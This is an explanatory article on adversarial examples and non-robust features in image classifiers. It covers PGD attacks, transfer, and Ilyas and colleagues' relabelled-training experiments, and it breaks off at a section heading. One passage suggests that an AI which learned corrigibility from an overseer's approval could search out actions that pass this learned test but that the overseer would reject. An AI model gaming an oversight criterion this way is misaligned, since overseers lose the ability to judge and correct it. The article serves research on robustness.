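# Non-robust features and the fragility of learned classifiers for clear human categories

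## Clear categories, image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function that assigns a picture to a category, such as cat or dog. A training program creates one by fitting a neural network, which is a large adjustable formula, to thousands of photographs that people have labelled. On some standard collections of photographs, the best networks make fewer mistakes than people do. But a change too small for anyone to see can switch these networks' answers from cat to dog. Researchers call a picture that has been deliberately altered in this way an *adversarial example*.

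Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples fool classifiers because classifiers rely partly on *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the category but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. If they are right, a classifier can score almost perfectly on a category that everybody finds clear while relying on something other than what people see. This also matters for AI safety, because some proposals would have a system learn from human approval which behaviour is acceptable.

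### People and classifiers on the same pictures

People can tell cats from dogs so easily that the task once served as a security check. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) described a test, designed to keep automated programs out of websites, that showed visitors twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out the cats. People solved it 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds, so their error rate on a single photograph must have been below 0.4%. The designers expected a computer to have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving it, barring a major advance in machine vision. Golle, in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, then described a classifier, trained on colour and texture, that labelled 82.7% of the photographs correctly, enough to solve a set of twelve about one time in ten.

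Much of the research on adversarial examples uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of the pictures and test on the other 10,000. Ilyas and colleagues also used Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of the thousand categories of photographs in ImageNet into nine: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. All 118 of ImageNet's dog categories, for instance, count as "dog".

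CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that people stumble on them. When Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, had sixty students label the test pictures, they got 93.91% right, against 96.96% for the best network he tried. Most of the human error probably comes from blur. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), who collected 511,400 human judgements of the same pictures for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree. With sharp pictures and categories that don't overlap, they noted, people err too rarely for the errors to be of much use. (They also liked CIFAR-10 for containing some pictures that sit close to the line between two classes, so blur is not the whole story.)

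The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Ilyas and colleagues trained got 95.25% of the test pictures right, more than the students did. When the researchers attacked it with changes no larger overall than shifting every colour value by about one level out of 255, its accuracy fell to 4.49%. With changes twice that size, its accuracy fell to zero.

### How a classifier learns a boundary

A computer stores a CIFAR-10 picture as 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255 for each of its 1,024 pixels. The network turns those numbers into a score for each of the ten classes and outputs the class with the highest score. Training begins with arbitrary *weights*, the adjustable numbers in the network. The training program runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network and computes a *loss*, a number that is high when the correct labels get low scores. It then computes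 the *gradient* of the loss, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. It adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, then takes the next batch and repeats the process many thousands of times.

Each picture corresponds to a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, one for each number. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each category, and the *decision boundary* is the surface where its answer changes. The number of possible pictures of this size has about 7,400 digits, and nearly all of them look like static. Training pushes the classifier towards the right label on 50,000 photographs, and the test checks its answers on 10,000 more of the same sort. Neither step measures how close the boundary is to a photograph, so a cat picture can be classified correctly even when a tiny change in some untested direction would change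 the answer to "dog".

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a sketch of two groups of points that a straight line easily separates. A small square around each point represents all the small changes an attacker may make, and the same line cuts through some of these squares. A boundary that separates the two groups without cutting through any square has to be much more crooked.

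### Measuring a small change

Researchers commonly measure the size of a change in two ways, usually after rescaling the colour values to run from 0 to 1. The *L∞ norm* (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. The *L2 norm* is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values.

A common L∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 3% of the range. For an orange pixel with red at 200, green at 120 and blue at 64, this lets an attacker set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 56 to 72. The attacker can shift all 3,072 values in the image by the full 8/255 at once, which gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

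Ilyas and colleagues mostly worked with an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly, that comes to 0.009 per value, or between two and three levels out of 255. An attacker could also concentrate the whole change on a single value and move it by half its range. For Restricted ImageNet the limit was 3, but the images have many more values, so an even spread over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by about two levels.

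Neither norm measures what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their most attack-resistant network under the 8/255 limit. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label even for people. Those pictures are not proper adversarial examples, so some of the errors that benchmarks count against classifiers are ones a person would also make. The correction is modest, because the accuracy of ordinary classifiers still collapses under much smaller changes.

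### Finding an adversarial example

The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It uses the same kind of calculation as training, turned around. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, on the 0 to 255 scale, it goes like this:

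1. Take a picture and add a small random change, within the limit of 8 per colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. This gives, for each of the 3,072 values, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original picture. This is the "projection".
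5. Go back to step 2. Mądry and colleagues took seven rounds during training and twenty in their hardest test.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

where x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the weights, L the loss, α the step size and Π the projection. Under an L2 limit the steps have a fixed length, and the projection shortens the whole change instead of trimming single values. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, say "dog", lowers the loss for "dog" instead of raising the loss for "cat".

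PGD can fail to find an adversarial example that exists, so a classifier that withstands it is not proven robust. To test how much PGD misses, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and for each image the final losses were close together. This suggests that other gradient-based searches would not do much better, although the researchers accepted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

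*Adversarial training* runs PGD on each training picture and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered version. It makes classifiers considerably harder to fool, but has a drawback described in a later section.

### Transfer

PGD needs the weights of the network it attacks. An attacker can often do without them, because an adversarial example made for one network tends to fool others. Researchers call this *transfer*. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that named adversarial examples, already reported it.

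Their cleanest test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They split its 60,000 training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Then they made the smallest changes to the test images that would fool a network trained on the first half every time. These changes barely transferred to a network of the same design trained on the second half, which got 5.9% of the altered images wrong, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When they enlarged the changes by about 40% on average, the second network's error rose to 43%, while random noise of equal strength still caused an error of only 2.7%. So the two networks shared a weakness even though they had no training images in common.

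Different networks also tend to give the same wrong answer to an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial digits for a deep network and tested a much simpler linear classifier on them. When both misclassified a digit, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time.

### Explanations before 2019

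One early suspicion was *overfitting*, in which a model fits accidents of its training sample along with the general pattern. On this view, the boundary between categories is sound near the training pictures but arbitrary elsewhere, and an attacker finds the places where it lies too close to a picture.

The transfer of adversarial examples between networks makes the overfitting account hard to believe. Two networks trained on separate halves of the data would fit different accidents, so they have no obvious reason to share the resulting quirks, still less to agree on which wrong class to give. Szegedy and colleagues drew the same conclusion. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the account another way. If the errors came from the quirks of single networks, averaging many networks should remove them, but attacks on an average of twelve networks still produced 91.1% errors. The essay *Ironing Out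 the Squiggles* compares the overfitting account to supposing that several hastily written programs all contain the same bug. One reader fairly replied that people solving the same programming puzzle often do write the same bug, though the puzzle explains a shared bug better than individual bad luck does.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too nearly linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value shifts by a small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the total moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a shift of 8/255, that is about 96m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are all equally large, they typically move the total by less than 2m. Thousands of invisible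 changes can therefore add up to a large change in the output if they all move it in the same direction. In their experiments, a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under such an attack. The explanation also accounts for why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models that learn the same task end up with similar weights. Ilyas and colleagues objected that it is incomplete, because less linear networks have not proved more robust and some adversarial examples don't follow the linear pattern.

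Other researchers looked to the geometry of high-dimensional space, where, for certain kinds of data, any boundary must pass close to a large share of the points. Geometry can't be the full explanation, because it would rule out the reasonably robust classifiers that adversarial training produces on real photographs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts a very clean example from the geometric work. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After a million training points, it made no errors on ten million new ones. Yet its boundary, which should have run between the spheres, was in the wrong place along most of its axes, and it did misclassify some points on the spheres. Theorists are still working on why small changes do so much damage, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer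 from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

### A clear concept and a learned boundary

The spheres show that a category can be clear to people even if a classifier's learned boundary does not follow it everywhere, a distinction people often miss. A concept is clear when the people who have it agree on nearly every case, as they do with cats and dogs, or as anyone would with the spheres after noticing that every point lies at a distance of either 1 or 1.3 from the center. That agreement does not show that a learned boundary is correct across an enormous space of inputs, most of which no photographer would produce and neither training nor testing covers. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to "a Potemkin village" because they work well on naturally occurring data but fail elsewhere. Arguing that a classifier has learned a category because the category is clear assumes that the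 boundary is correct throughout this space, and that assumption is false for ordinarily trained image classifiers.

The same gap matters for *corrigibility*, the disposition of an AI system to keep its overseers informed and let them correct it or shut it down. An *overseer* is the person or process whose judgements train and correct the system. Definitions of corrigibility vary in breadth. Paul Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* includes helping people find and fix their mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises and stay in control. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe an agent that follows a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. *Corrigibility Transformation* requires only goals that allow changes requested through designated channels. Even if people could recognise corrigible behaviour as readily as they recognise a cat, a system that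 learned to recognise it from an overseer's approval would still have a learned boundary, accurate on the kinds of behaviour the overseer had judged and unchecked elsewhere. If an AI then searched hard for actions that this boundary counts as corrigible, it could find some that pass the learned test but that the overseer would reject if they saw them clearly, much as PGD finds altered photographs that fool a classifier. Researchers dispute how far the comparison holds, and the answer depends largely on what the fragile patterns in image classifiers are.

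## What makes a feature useful, robust or non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a *feature* as any function that takes a picture and returns a number. This is much broader than the everyday sense, in which the features of a cat picture are things like ears and whiskers. One feature might measure how furry the picture looks. Another might add up all 3,072 colour values with weights that mean nothing to people. Ilyas and colleagues judge a feature by how well its number predicts the label, both for the original picture and after someone has altered it slightly.

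### The definitions

The definitions cover two categories, with the label y equal to +1 for one (say, dog) and −1 for the other (cat). Pictures and labels come from a distribution D, an imagined endless supply of labelled photographs. The training and test pictures are samples from D. Ilyas and colleagues shift and stretch each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over D, which puts all features on the same scale.

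A feature f is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

The symbol E stands for the average over the distribution. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the sign of the feature matches the label, so a high average means that the feature predicts the label well. Thanks to the scaling, the average cannot exceed 1, and if the two categories are equally common it is the ordinary correlation coefficient. (A feature with a negative correlation is just as informative, since one can use −f instead.)

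A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to the picture x, such as all changes with an L2 norm of at most 0.5. "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. The attacker knows the right label and picks a separate change for each picture.

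A *useful, non-robust feature* is one that is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. Its average under attack is therefore negative, so an attacker can not only erase the feature's information but make it point to the wrong category on average. Whether a feature is robust also depends on Δ, the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. If attackers could repaint the whole picture, no feature would be robust.

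When there are more than two categories, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines a feature for class c as robust if it stays correlated with c under the worst small change, and non-robust if it becomes correlated with another class instead.

### Why ordinary training ignores the difference

In this framework a classifier multiplies each of its features by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. A neural network fits the description if one takes its features to be the outputs of its second-to-last layer. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is

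$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big] = -\,b\,\mathbb{E}[y]-\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$$

The right-hand side depends on each feature only through its correlation with the label. Giving weight to a feature lowers the loss in proportion to that correlation, and the formula contains no δ. A robust feature and a non-robust one that both have a correlation of 0.9 are therefore interchangeable in training.

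Real loss functions are more complicated, but they too depend only on the unaltered photographs, so they don't favour a feature for being robust. A network's design may still affect which of several predictive features it learns, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics.

Under adversarial training, a feature that an attacker can reverse raises the loss, so training tends to give it less weight. For losses that are linear in the features, *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) attributes the entire trade-off between accuracy and robustness to non-robust features.

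### A worked example

The framework grew out of a simpler model that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) published in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their data are artificial, which makes it possible to calculate everything exactly. Suppose each example has a label of +1 or −1, with equal chances, and 10,001 coordinates:

- The first coordinate equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
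- Each of the other 10,000 coordinates is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0.03 times the label and variance 1.

The sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging 10,000 of them divides the noise by 100, so the average has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when the noise pushes it more than three standard deviations toward the opposite label, so it classifies 99.87% of examples correctly.

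An attacker who can shift every coordinate by up to 0.06 can move the mean of the average from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. The shift is small compared with a weak coordinate's standard deviation of 1. It moves the first coordinate from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −1.06, so that coordinate's sign doesn't change.

The definitions apply to features with variance 1, so we must rescale the average. Its variance over both labels together is 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.001, so its standard deviation is 0.0316 and its correlation with the label is 0.03/0.0316, or about 0.95. The first coordinate already has variance 1, and its correlation with the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

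| Feature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with the label | The same quantity under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak coordinate | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of the 10,000 | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average is the better feature by the only standard that ordinary training applies, and the attacker can turn it around completely.

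Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on these data, any classifier's accuracy under this attack is at most 19 times its ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%. The first coordinate is wrong in 5% of examples. A classifier with only 1% error must get at least four fifths of these right, which it can do only by following the weak coordinates instead of the first. When the attacker reverses the weak coordinates of an example whose first coordinate is right, the result looks exactly like an example from the other category whose first coordinate is wrong. The classifier therefore follows the weak coordinates at least four times in five here too, and gets the wrong answer. It gets at most a fifth of these examples right, and since they make up 95% of the data, its accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that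 uses only the first coordinate gets 95% right with or without the attack.

Attacks on these data transfer between classifiers because every accurate classifier uses the same weak coordinates, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, whereas the robust one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold.

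The trade-off may not carry over to cats and dogs. Tsipras and colleagues built their data so that no classifier could be both robust and more than 99% accurate, but people seem to show that such a classifier exists for many photographs. Tsipras and colleagues respond that machines beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people disregard, and that a network may rely on such features even where a perfect robust classifier is available. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution where this happens. Many boundaries separate its two categories perfectly, and one of those boundaries is also perfectly robust, but ordinary training settles on a fragile one.

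### Two ways of measuring distance

In the worked example, 0.06 is a small shift by the measure that people chose, the L∞ norm. For the average it amounts to six standard deviations of noise. Ilyas and colleagues studied this kind of mismatch in a second artificial problem, where each category is a cloud of points with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The two clouds have the same shape and lie on opposite sides of the origin:

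$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\cdot\mu_*,\ \Sigma_*)$$

The vector μ\* is the centre of the cloud for y = +1, and the covariance matrix Σ\* describes how widely the clouds spread in each direction. Training fits the centre μ and covariance Σ that make the data most probable, and with unlimited data these match the true values. The classifier then predicts the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. The inverse gives extra weight to directions in which the clouds are narrow, because even a small displacement is strong evidence where points hardly vary.

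This gives the data a distance of their own, the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures each displacement in standard deviations:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

A step of 0.3 is 3 standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, but 0.3 standard deviations where it is 1. The L2 norm, which limits the attacker, is 0.3 for both steps.

Theorem 1 of Ilyas and colleagues calculates what the difference costs. Instead of a fixed limit, the attacker pays a penalty for the size of the change, weighted by a constant C that is large enough to keep the attack finite. The attack then raises the average loss of the ordinarily trained model by

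$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}-\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{tr}\left[\left(I+(C\,\Sigma_*-I)^{-1}\right)^2\right]-d$$

where d is the number of dimensions, I the identity matrix and tr the sum of the entries on the diagonal. If the variances along the separate axes are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the formula becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^2-d$$

The fraction is the factor by which the best attack stretches a point's distance from its centre along that axis, and it rises steeply as the variance falls towards 1/C. For a given total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal. The cloud is then round, and the data's own distance is the L2 norm up to a constant factor. In two dimensions, with a total variance of 2 and C = 10, a round cloud (variances 1 and 1) gives an increase of 0.47, while a flattened one (variances 1.8 and 0.2) gives 3.12.

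The loss in the theorem increases even for a round cloud, so misalignment of the two distances explains only the increase beyond that amount. Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion that vulnerability arises exactly from this misalignment is therefore a little too strong. The loss also measures how improbable an altered point looks as a member of its own category, which is related to how often the classifier changes its answer but not the same as it.

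Still, the theorem shows why more data of the same sort would not help. The model in it has already learned the true centre and covariance. It is vulnerable because people measure the changes that fool it with a distance measure that isn't in the data. People prefer that measure because they overlook changes that are small by it. A creature that could clearly see changes along the directions in which the data vary little would find the attacks obvious. For this reason Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Anyone who wants a classifier to respect the human distance measure has to build it into training, and adversarial training does so by blending it with the one learned from the data. They also warn that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its answers can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

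The definitions depend on a measure of how large a change is, which also limits where they apply. For pictures, the L2 norm is a crude but workable approximation of which changes people overlook. The behaviour of an AI system has no obvious equivalent, so the robustness of a feature of that behaviour is undefined until someone specifies which changes to the behaviour count as small.

### Two kinds of fragile feature

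Linear features make it possible to see what the definition lets in. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked at features of the form f(x) = aᵀx / ‖a‖_Σ, where a is a list of weights and ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum aᵀx. For such a feature, the effect of a change δ is the same whatever picture the attacker starts from. The usefulness under attack therefore splits into two parts:

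$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first part is the correlation with the label. The second is the feature's non-robustness, where ε is the size limit and ‖a‖\* is the furthest that a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum. Under an L∞ limit, ‖a‖\* is the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the worked example, the weights of the average add up to 1 and its standard deviation is 0.0316, so a limit of 0.06 lowers its correlation by 0.06/0.0316, or 1.90, from 0.95 to −0.95, as in the table. The first coordinate's correlation falls by only 0.06. A linear feature is fragile if it varies little over the data compared with how far an attacker can push it.

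Goh then looked for useful but fragile features in real pictures of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. He broke the pictures into a standard set of patterns, from coarse to fine, and plotted each pattern's usefulness against its robustness. The finer patterns were both less robust and less useful. No single pattern was both useful and fragile, so he built such features by combining patterns in two ways.

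One way to build a useful, non-robust feature is to take all the patterns below some level of robustness, give each the sign that agrees with the label, and add them up. The average in the worked example was built this way. Each pattern contributes a little real information, and the sum is useful but fragile. Goh considers this construction the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the robust feature has a correlation of 0.9 with the label and loses 0.06 under attack, while the useless feature has no correlation but an attacker can move it by 3. If the two are independent, their rescaled sum has a correlation of 0.9/√2, or 0.64. Under attack this falls to (0.9 − 0.06 − 3)/√2, or −1.53. The attacked value can drop below −1 because the rescaling happens before the attack. The mixture fits the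 definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although all its information about the label comes from the robust part.

If classifiers were fragile only because of contamination, a better training method could remove the useless part without losing accuracy, but with the first construction, removing the fragile patterns discards information. The definition does not distinguish these two cases, and Goh described finding a definition that does as an open problem.

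Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point and added a remark on it to their paper. But they argued that their experiments rule out contamination as the explanation, even though their definition doesn't. In one experiment they altered pictures towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new classifier on them. It did far better than chance on ordinary test pictures. If the features had been contaminated, the attack would have reversed only their useless part. The robust part would still have indicated the original class, now paired with a wrong label, and the new classifier would have failed. Goh found it surprising that the experiment could distinguish the two constructions.

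### Is the definition empty?

Nakkiran (2019) raised a more radical objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He argued that the definition is vacuous because every distribution has non-robust features in this sense. He pointed out that for any robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on the whole data distribution.

Such a twin can be built from a robust feature f, such as overall brightness in a collection of pictures that are all nearly black or nearly white. The twin equals f on every picture the distribution can produce and has the opposite sign to f on pictures just outside it. The two features are identical on real data, so they are equally useful, but a tiny change that takes a picture outside the distribution reverses the twin. Because the definition of a feature allows any function, including this one, finding that a set of photographs "has non-robust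 features" gives us no information about the photographs.

The objection is logically correct. Engstrom and colleagues did not answer it directly in their reply to Nakkiran, which is mainly about whether all adversarial examples come from features. But they told Goh that the framework was meant to describe and predict their experiments, which show more than the definition captures, and that answer applies here too. An artificial twin satisfies the definition because of how it behaves in the gaps between real pictures. There is no reason for a newly trained network to behave in the same arbitrary way in the same gaps, so it is hard to see how twins could explain why new networks learn from altered pictures and then succeed on unaltered ones. The definition alone guarantees that some non-robust features exist, so the evidence for them has to come from the experiments.

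Nakkiran also observed that the definition depends heavily on which functions are considered, and later researchers have responded by narrowing the choice. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) counted only the outputs of a trained network's second-to-last layer as features. They also distinguished the feature, which belongs to the network, from the *pattern* in the image that it responds to.

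Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) defined features more mathematically in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* Extremely wide networks trained in very small steps behave like kernel machines, a simpler kind of model that can be written down before training begins. Tsilivis and Kempe split this model into a fixed list of component functions and treated these as the features. The leading components looked similar across seven network designs and included most of the robust features. Some of the other components were useful but non-robust. This is decent evidence that predictive but fragile features exist without anyone contriving them, though the networks used in practice depart from the simplified theory.

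Tsilivis and Kempe also changed the test for robustness from correlation to accuracy. They call a feature non-robust only if an attacker can push its accuracy to zero or very near it. Some features that are non-robust under the correlation test are therefore robust under theirs, such as a single weak coordinate in the worked example. Ilyas and colleagues would call it non-robust because an attack changes its correlation from 0.03 to −0.03, but Tsilivis and Kempe would call it robust because its accuracy under attack is still 48.8%. An appendix to *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) uses another test, under which a feature is non-robust if small changes can make its values for the two categories nearly indistinguishable.

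The average of the weak coordinates is non-robust under every definition of "non-robust feature", and the definitions differ only on weaker or stranger cases. Researchers who need to be certain which features are robust still have to construct the data themselves. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) does this by making robust features strong and few and non-robust features faint and numerous, but even it presents its version as an approximation of what Ilyas and colleagues meant.

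### Non-robust features and spurious cues

People often confuse non-robust features with *spurious cues*, which predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what makes the label correct. Waterbirds, a standard test dataset, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of places. In 95% of the training pictures, land birds appear over land and water birds over water. A classifier can therefore do well on these pictures by using the background, but it then fails on a duck in a forest.

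A picture's background can be a robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because it is large and obvious, and an invisible change doesn't turn a lake into a forest. A classifier that relies on the background can still fail in a new setting. A non-robust feature holds up on new photographs of the same sort but fails when somebody deliberately alters a photograph. A cue can have both weaknesses, and an ordinary test set exposes neither. Researchers use PGD to test for weakness to deliberate changes, and they collect or compose pictures that break the usual association between background and object to test for failure in new settings.

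In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that a cue with no bearing on a picture's content can make classifiers more robust to small changes. They gave most CIFAR-10 pictures in five of the classes a slight red tint and most pictures in the other five a slight green one, and varied how reliably the tint went with the class. The more reliable the tint was, the better the trained networks withstood attacks on pictures that kept it.

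They also tested twenty adversarially trained networks on pictures with swapped backgrounds. Nine of the ten networks trained against L2 attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks when the new background came from a random class instead of the right one. One lost 18.9% of its accuracy, against 9.7% for the ordinary network of the same design. Their explanation is that an attacker with a fixed L2 limit must spread changes more thinly when the classifier uses more features, so using the background as well as the object makes the classifier more robust. An L∞ limit lets the attacker change extra features without changing the others any less, and the effect was weaker there: five of the ten networks trained against L∞ attacks did worse than ordinary ones.

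The effect can even reverse. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) used artificial data with one genuine and one spurious feature. Training on L∞-perturbed examples made classifiers rely less on the spurious feature when its link to the label was moderately strong. When the link was very strong, this happened only if the genuine feature was easier to learn than the spurious one.

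## Training on images whose only correct cues are non-robust

An ordinary photograph of a cat contains both robust and non-robust features that indicate "cat", so a classifier's accuracy on such photographs isn't enough to determine which features it uses. Ilyas and colleagues separated the two by slightly altering training pictures and changing their labels, so that only the non-robust features matched the new labels. If a new classifier trained on these pictures could then recognise ordinary photographs, it would have to be using non-robust features.

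### How the training sets are made

For CIFAR-10 the procedure runs as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 training pictures. Ilyas and colleagues used ResNet-50, a common network design with 50 layers.
2. Choose a target class t for each training picture.
3. Run PGD on the picture to lower the classifier's loss for t, in 100 steps of length 0.1, keeping the total change within an L2 norm of 0.5.
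4. Replace the picture's label with t.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on the original test pictures with their correct labels.

After step 3, the first classifier assigns the image to class t with high confidence, but a person sees no difference. A dog image that PGD has pushed towards "cat" and that is now labelled "cat" looks like an ordinary picture of a dog with the wrong label.

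Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes in two ways. For the *random-target set*, they drew t at random from all the classes, separately for each picture. The draw includes the picture's own class, so about one in ten CIFAR-10 pictures keeps its correct label. The pictures labelled "cat" are an even mixture of all the classes, including cats, dogs and trucks, so the visible shape doesn't help predict the label.

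In the *fixed-target set*, the new label is always the next class in the list. Every bird is labeled "cat", every cat "deer", every dog "frog", and every truck, the last class in the list, "airplane". The visible shape therefore predicts the label perfectly, but the label is wrong for that shape. A network that learned to match shapes to these labels would call ordinary birds cats and score close to zero on the test, well below the 10% it could get by guessing.

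The intended correlations between features and labels are these:

| | Ordinary photographs | Random-target set | Fixed-target set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust features | positive | about zero | negative |
| Non-robust features | positive | positive | positive |

The real datasets only approximate this pattern, because nobody can list a photograph's features and adjust them one by one. Ilyas and colleagues relied on a trained network to find the non-robust features and on small changes to the images to leave the robust ones unchanged.

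The fixed-target set is the harder test. To do better than chance on it, a network must learn the faint pattern that PGD added and rely on it more than on the easily visible shapes, which predicted the training labels just as well.

The experiment is informative because the new network is tested on unaltered photographs. It can succeed only if the pattern that PGD adds to push a picture towards "cat" also occurs, in some form, in real photographs of cats. If PGD had merely added a meaningless speckle that happens to make the first classifier answer "cat", the new network would learn to detect the speckle, since every training picture labelled "cat" would contain it. But ordinary photographs of cats don't contain the speckle, so the network would have no cue to use in the test.

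### The results

The new networks did succeed, on both collections of photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing among the classes | 10% | 11% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because the ten classes are equally common. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories included are dogs. If each category supplies the same number of test photographs, a classifier that labeled every photograph "dog" would get 58% right, not far below 64.4%. Neither altered training set encourages this, since the random targets are spread evenly over the classes and the fixed targets give all the dogs some other label. Still, the comparison with 11% makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

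Ilyas and colleagues also checked that they had not tuned their networks to the quirks of one widely used test set. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a second set of test pictures that other researchers had collected and on which ordinary classifiers lose accuracy. The network trained on random targets classified 55% of these pictures correctly, and the one trained on fixed targets 44%. Both scores were higher than the usual relation between accuracy on the two test sets would predict.

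CIFAR-10 contains patterns that predict the class of new photographs and that small changes to an image can control. A network can learn enough from these patterns alone to classify new photographs correctly more than four times as often as it would by guessing, even when every visible shape in its training set is misleading.

### Which cue the new network followed

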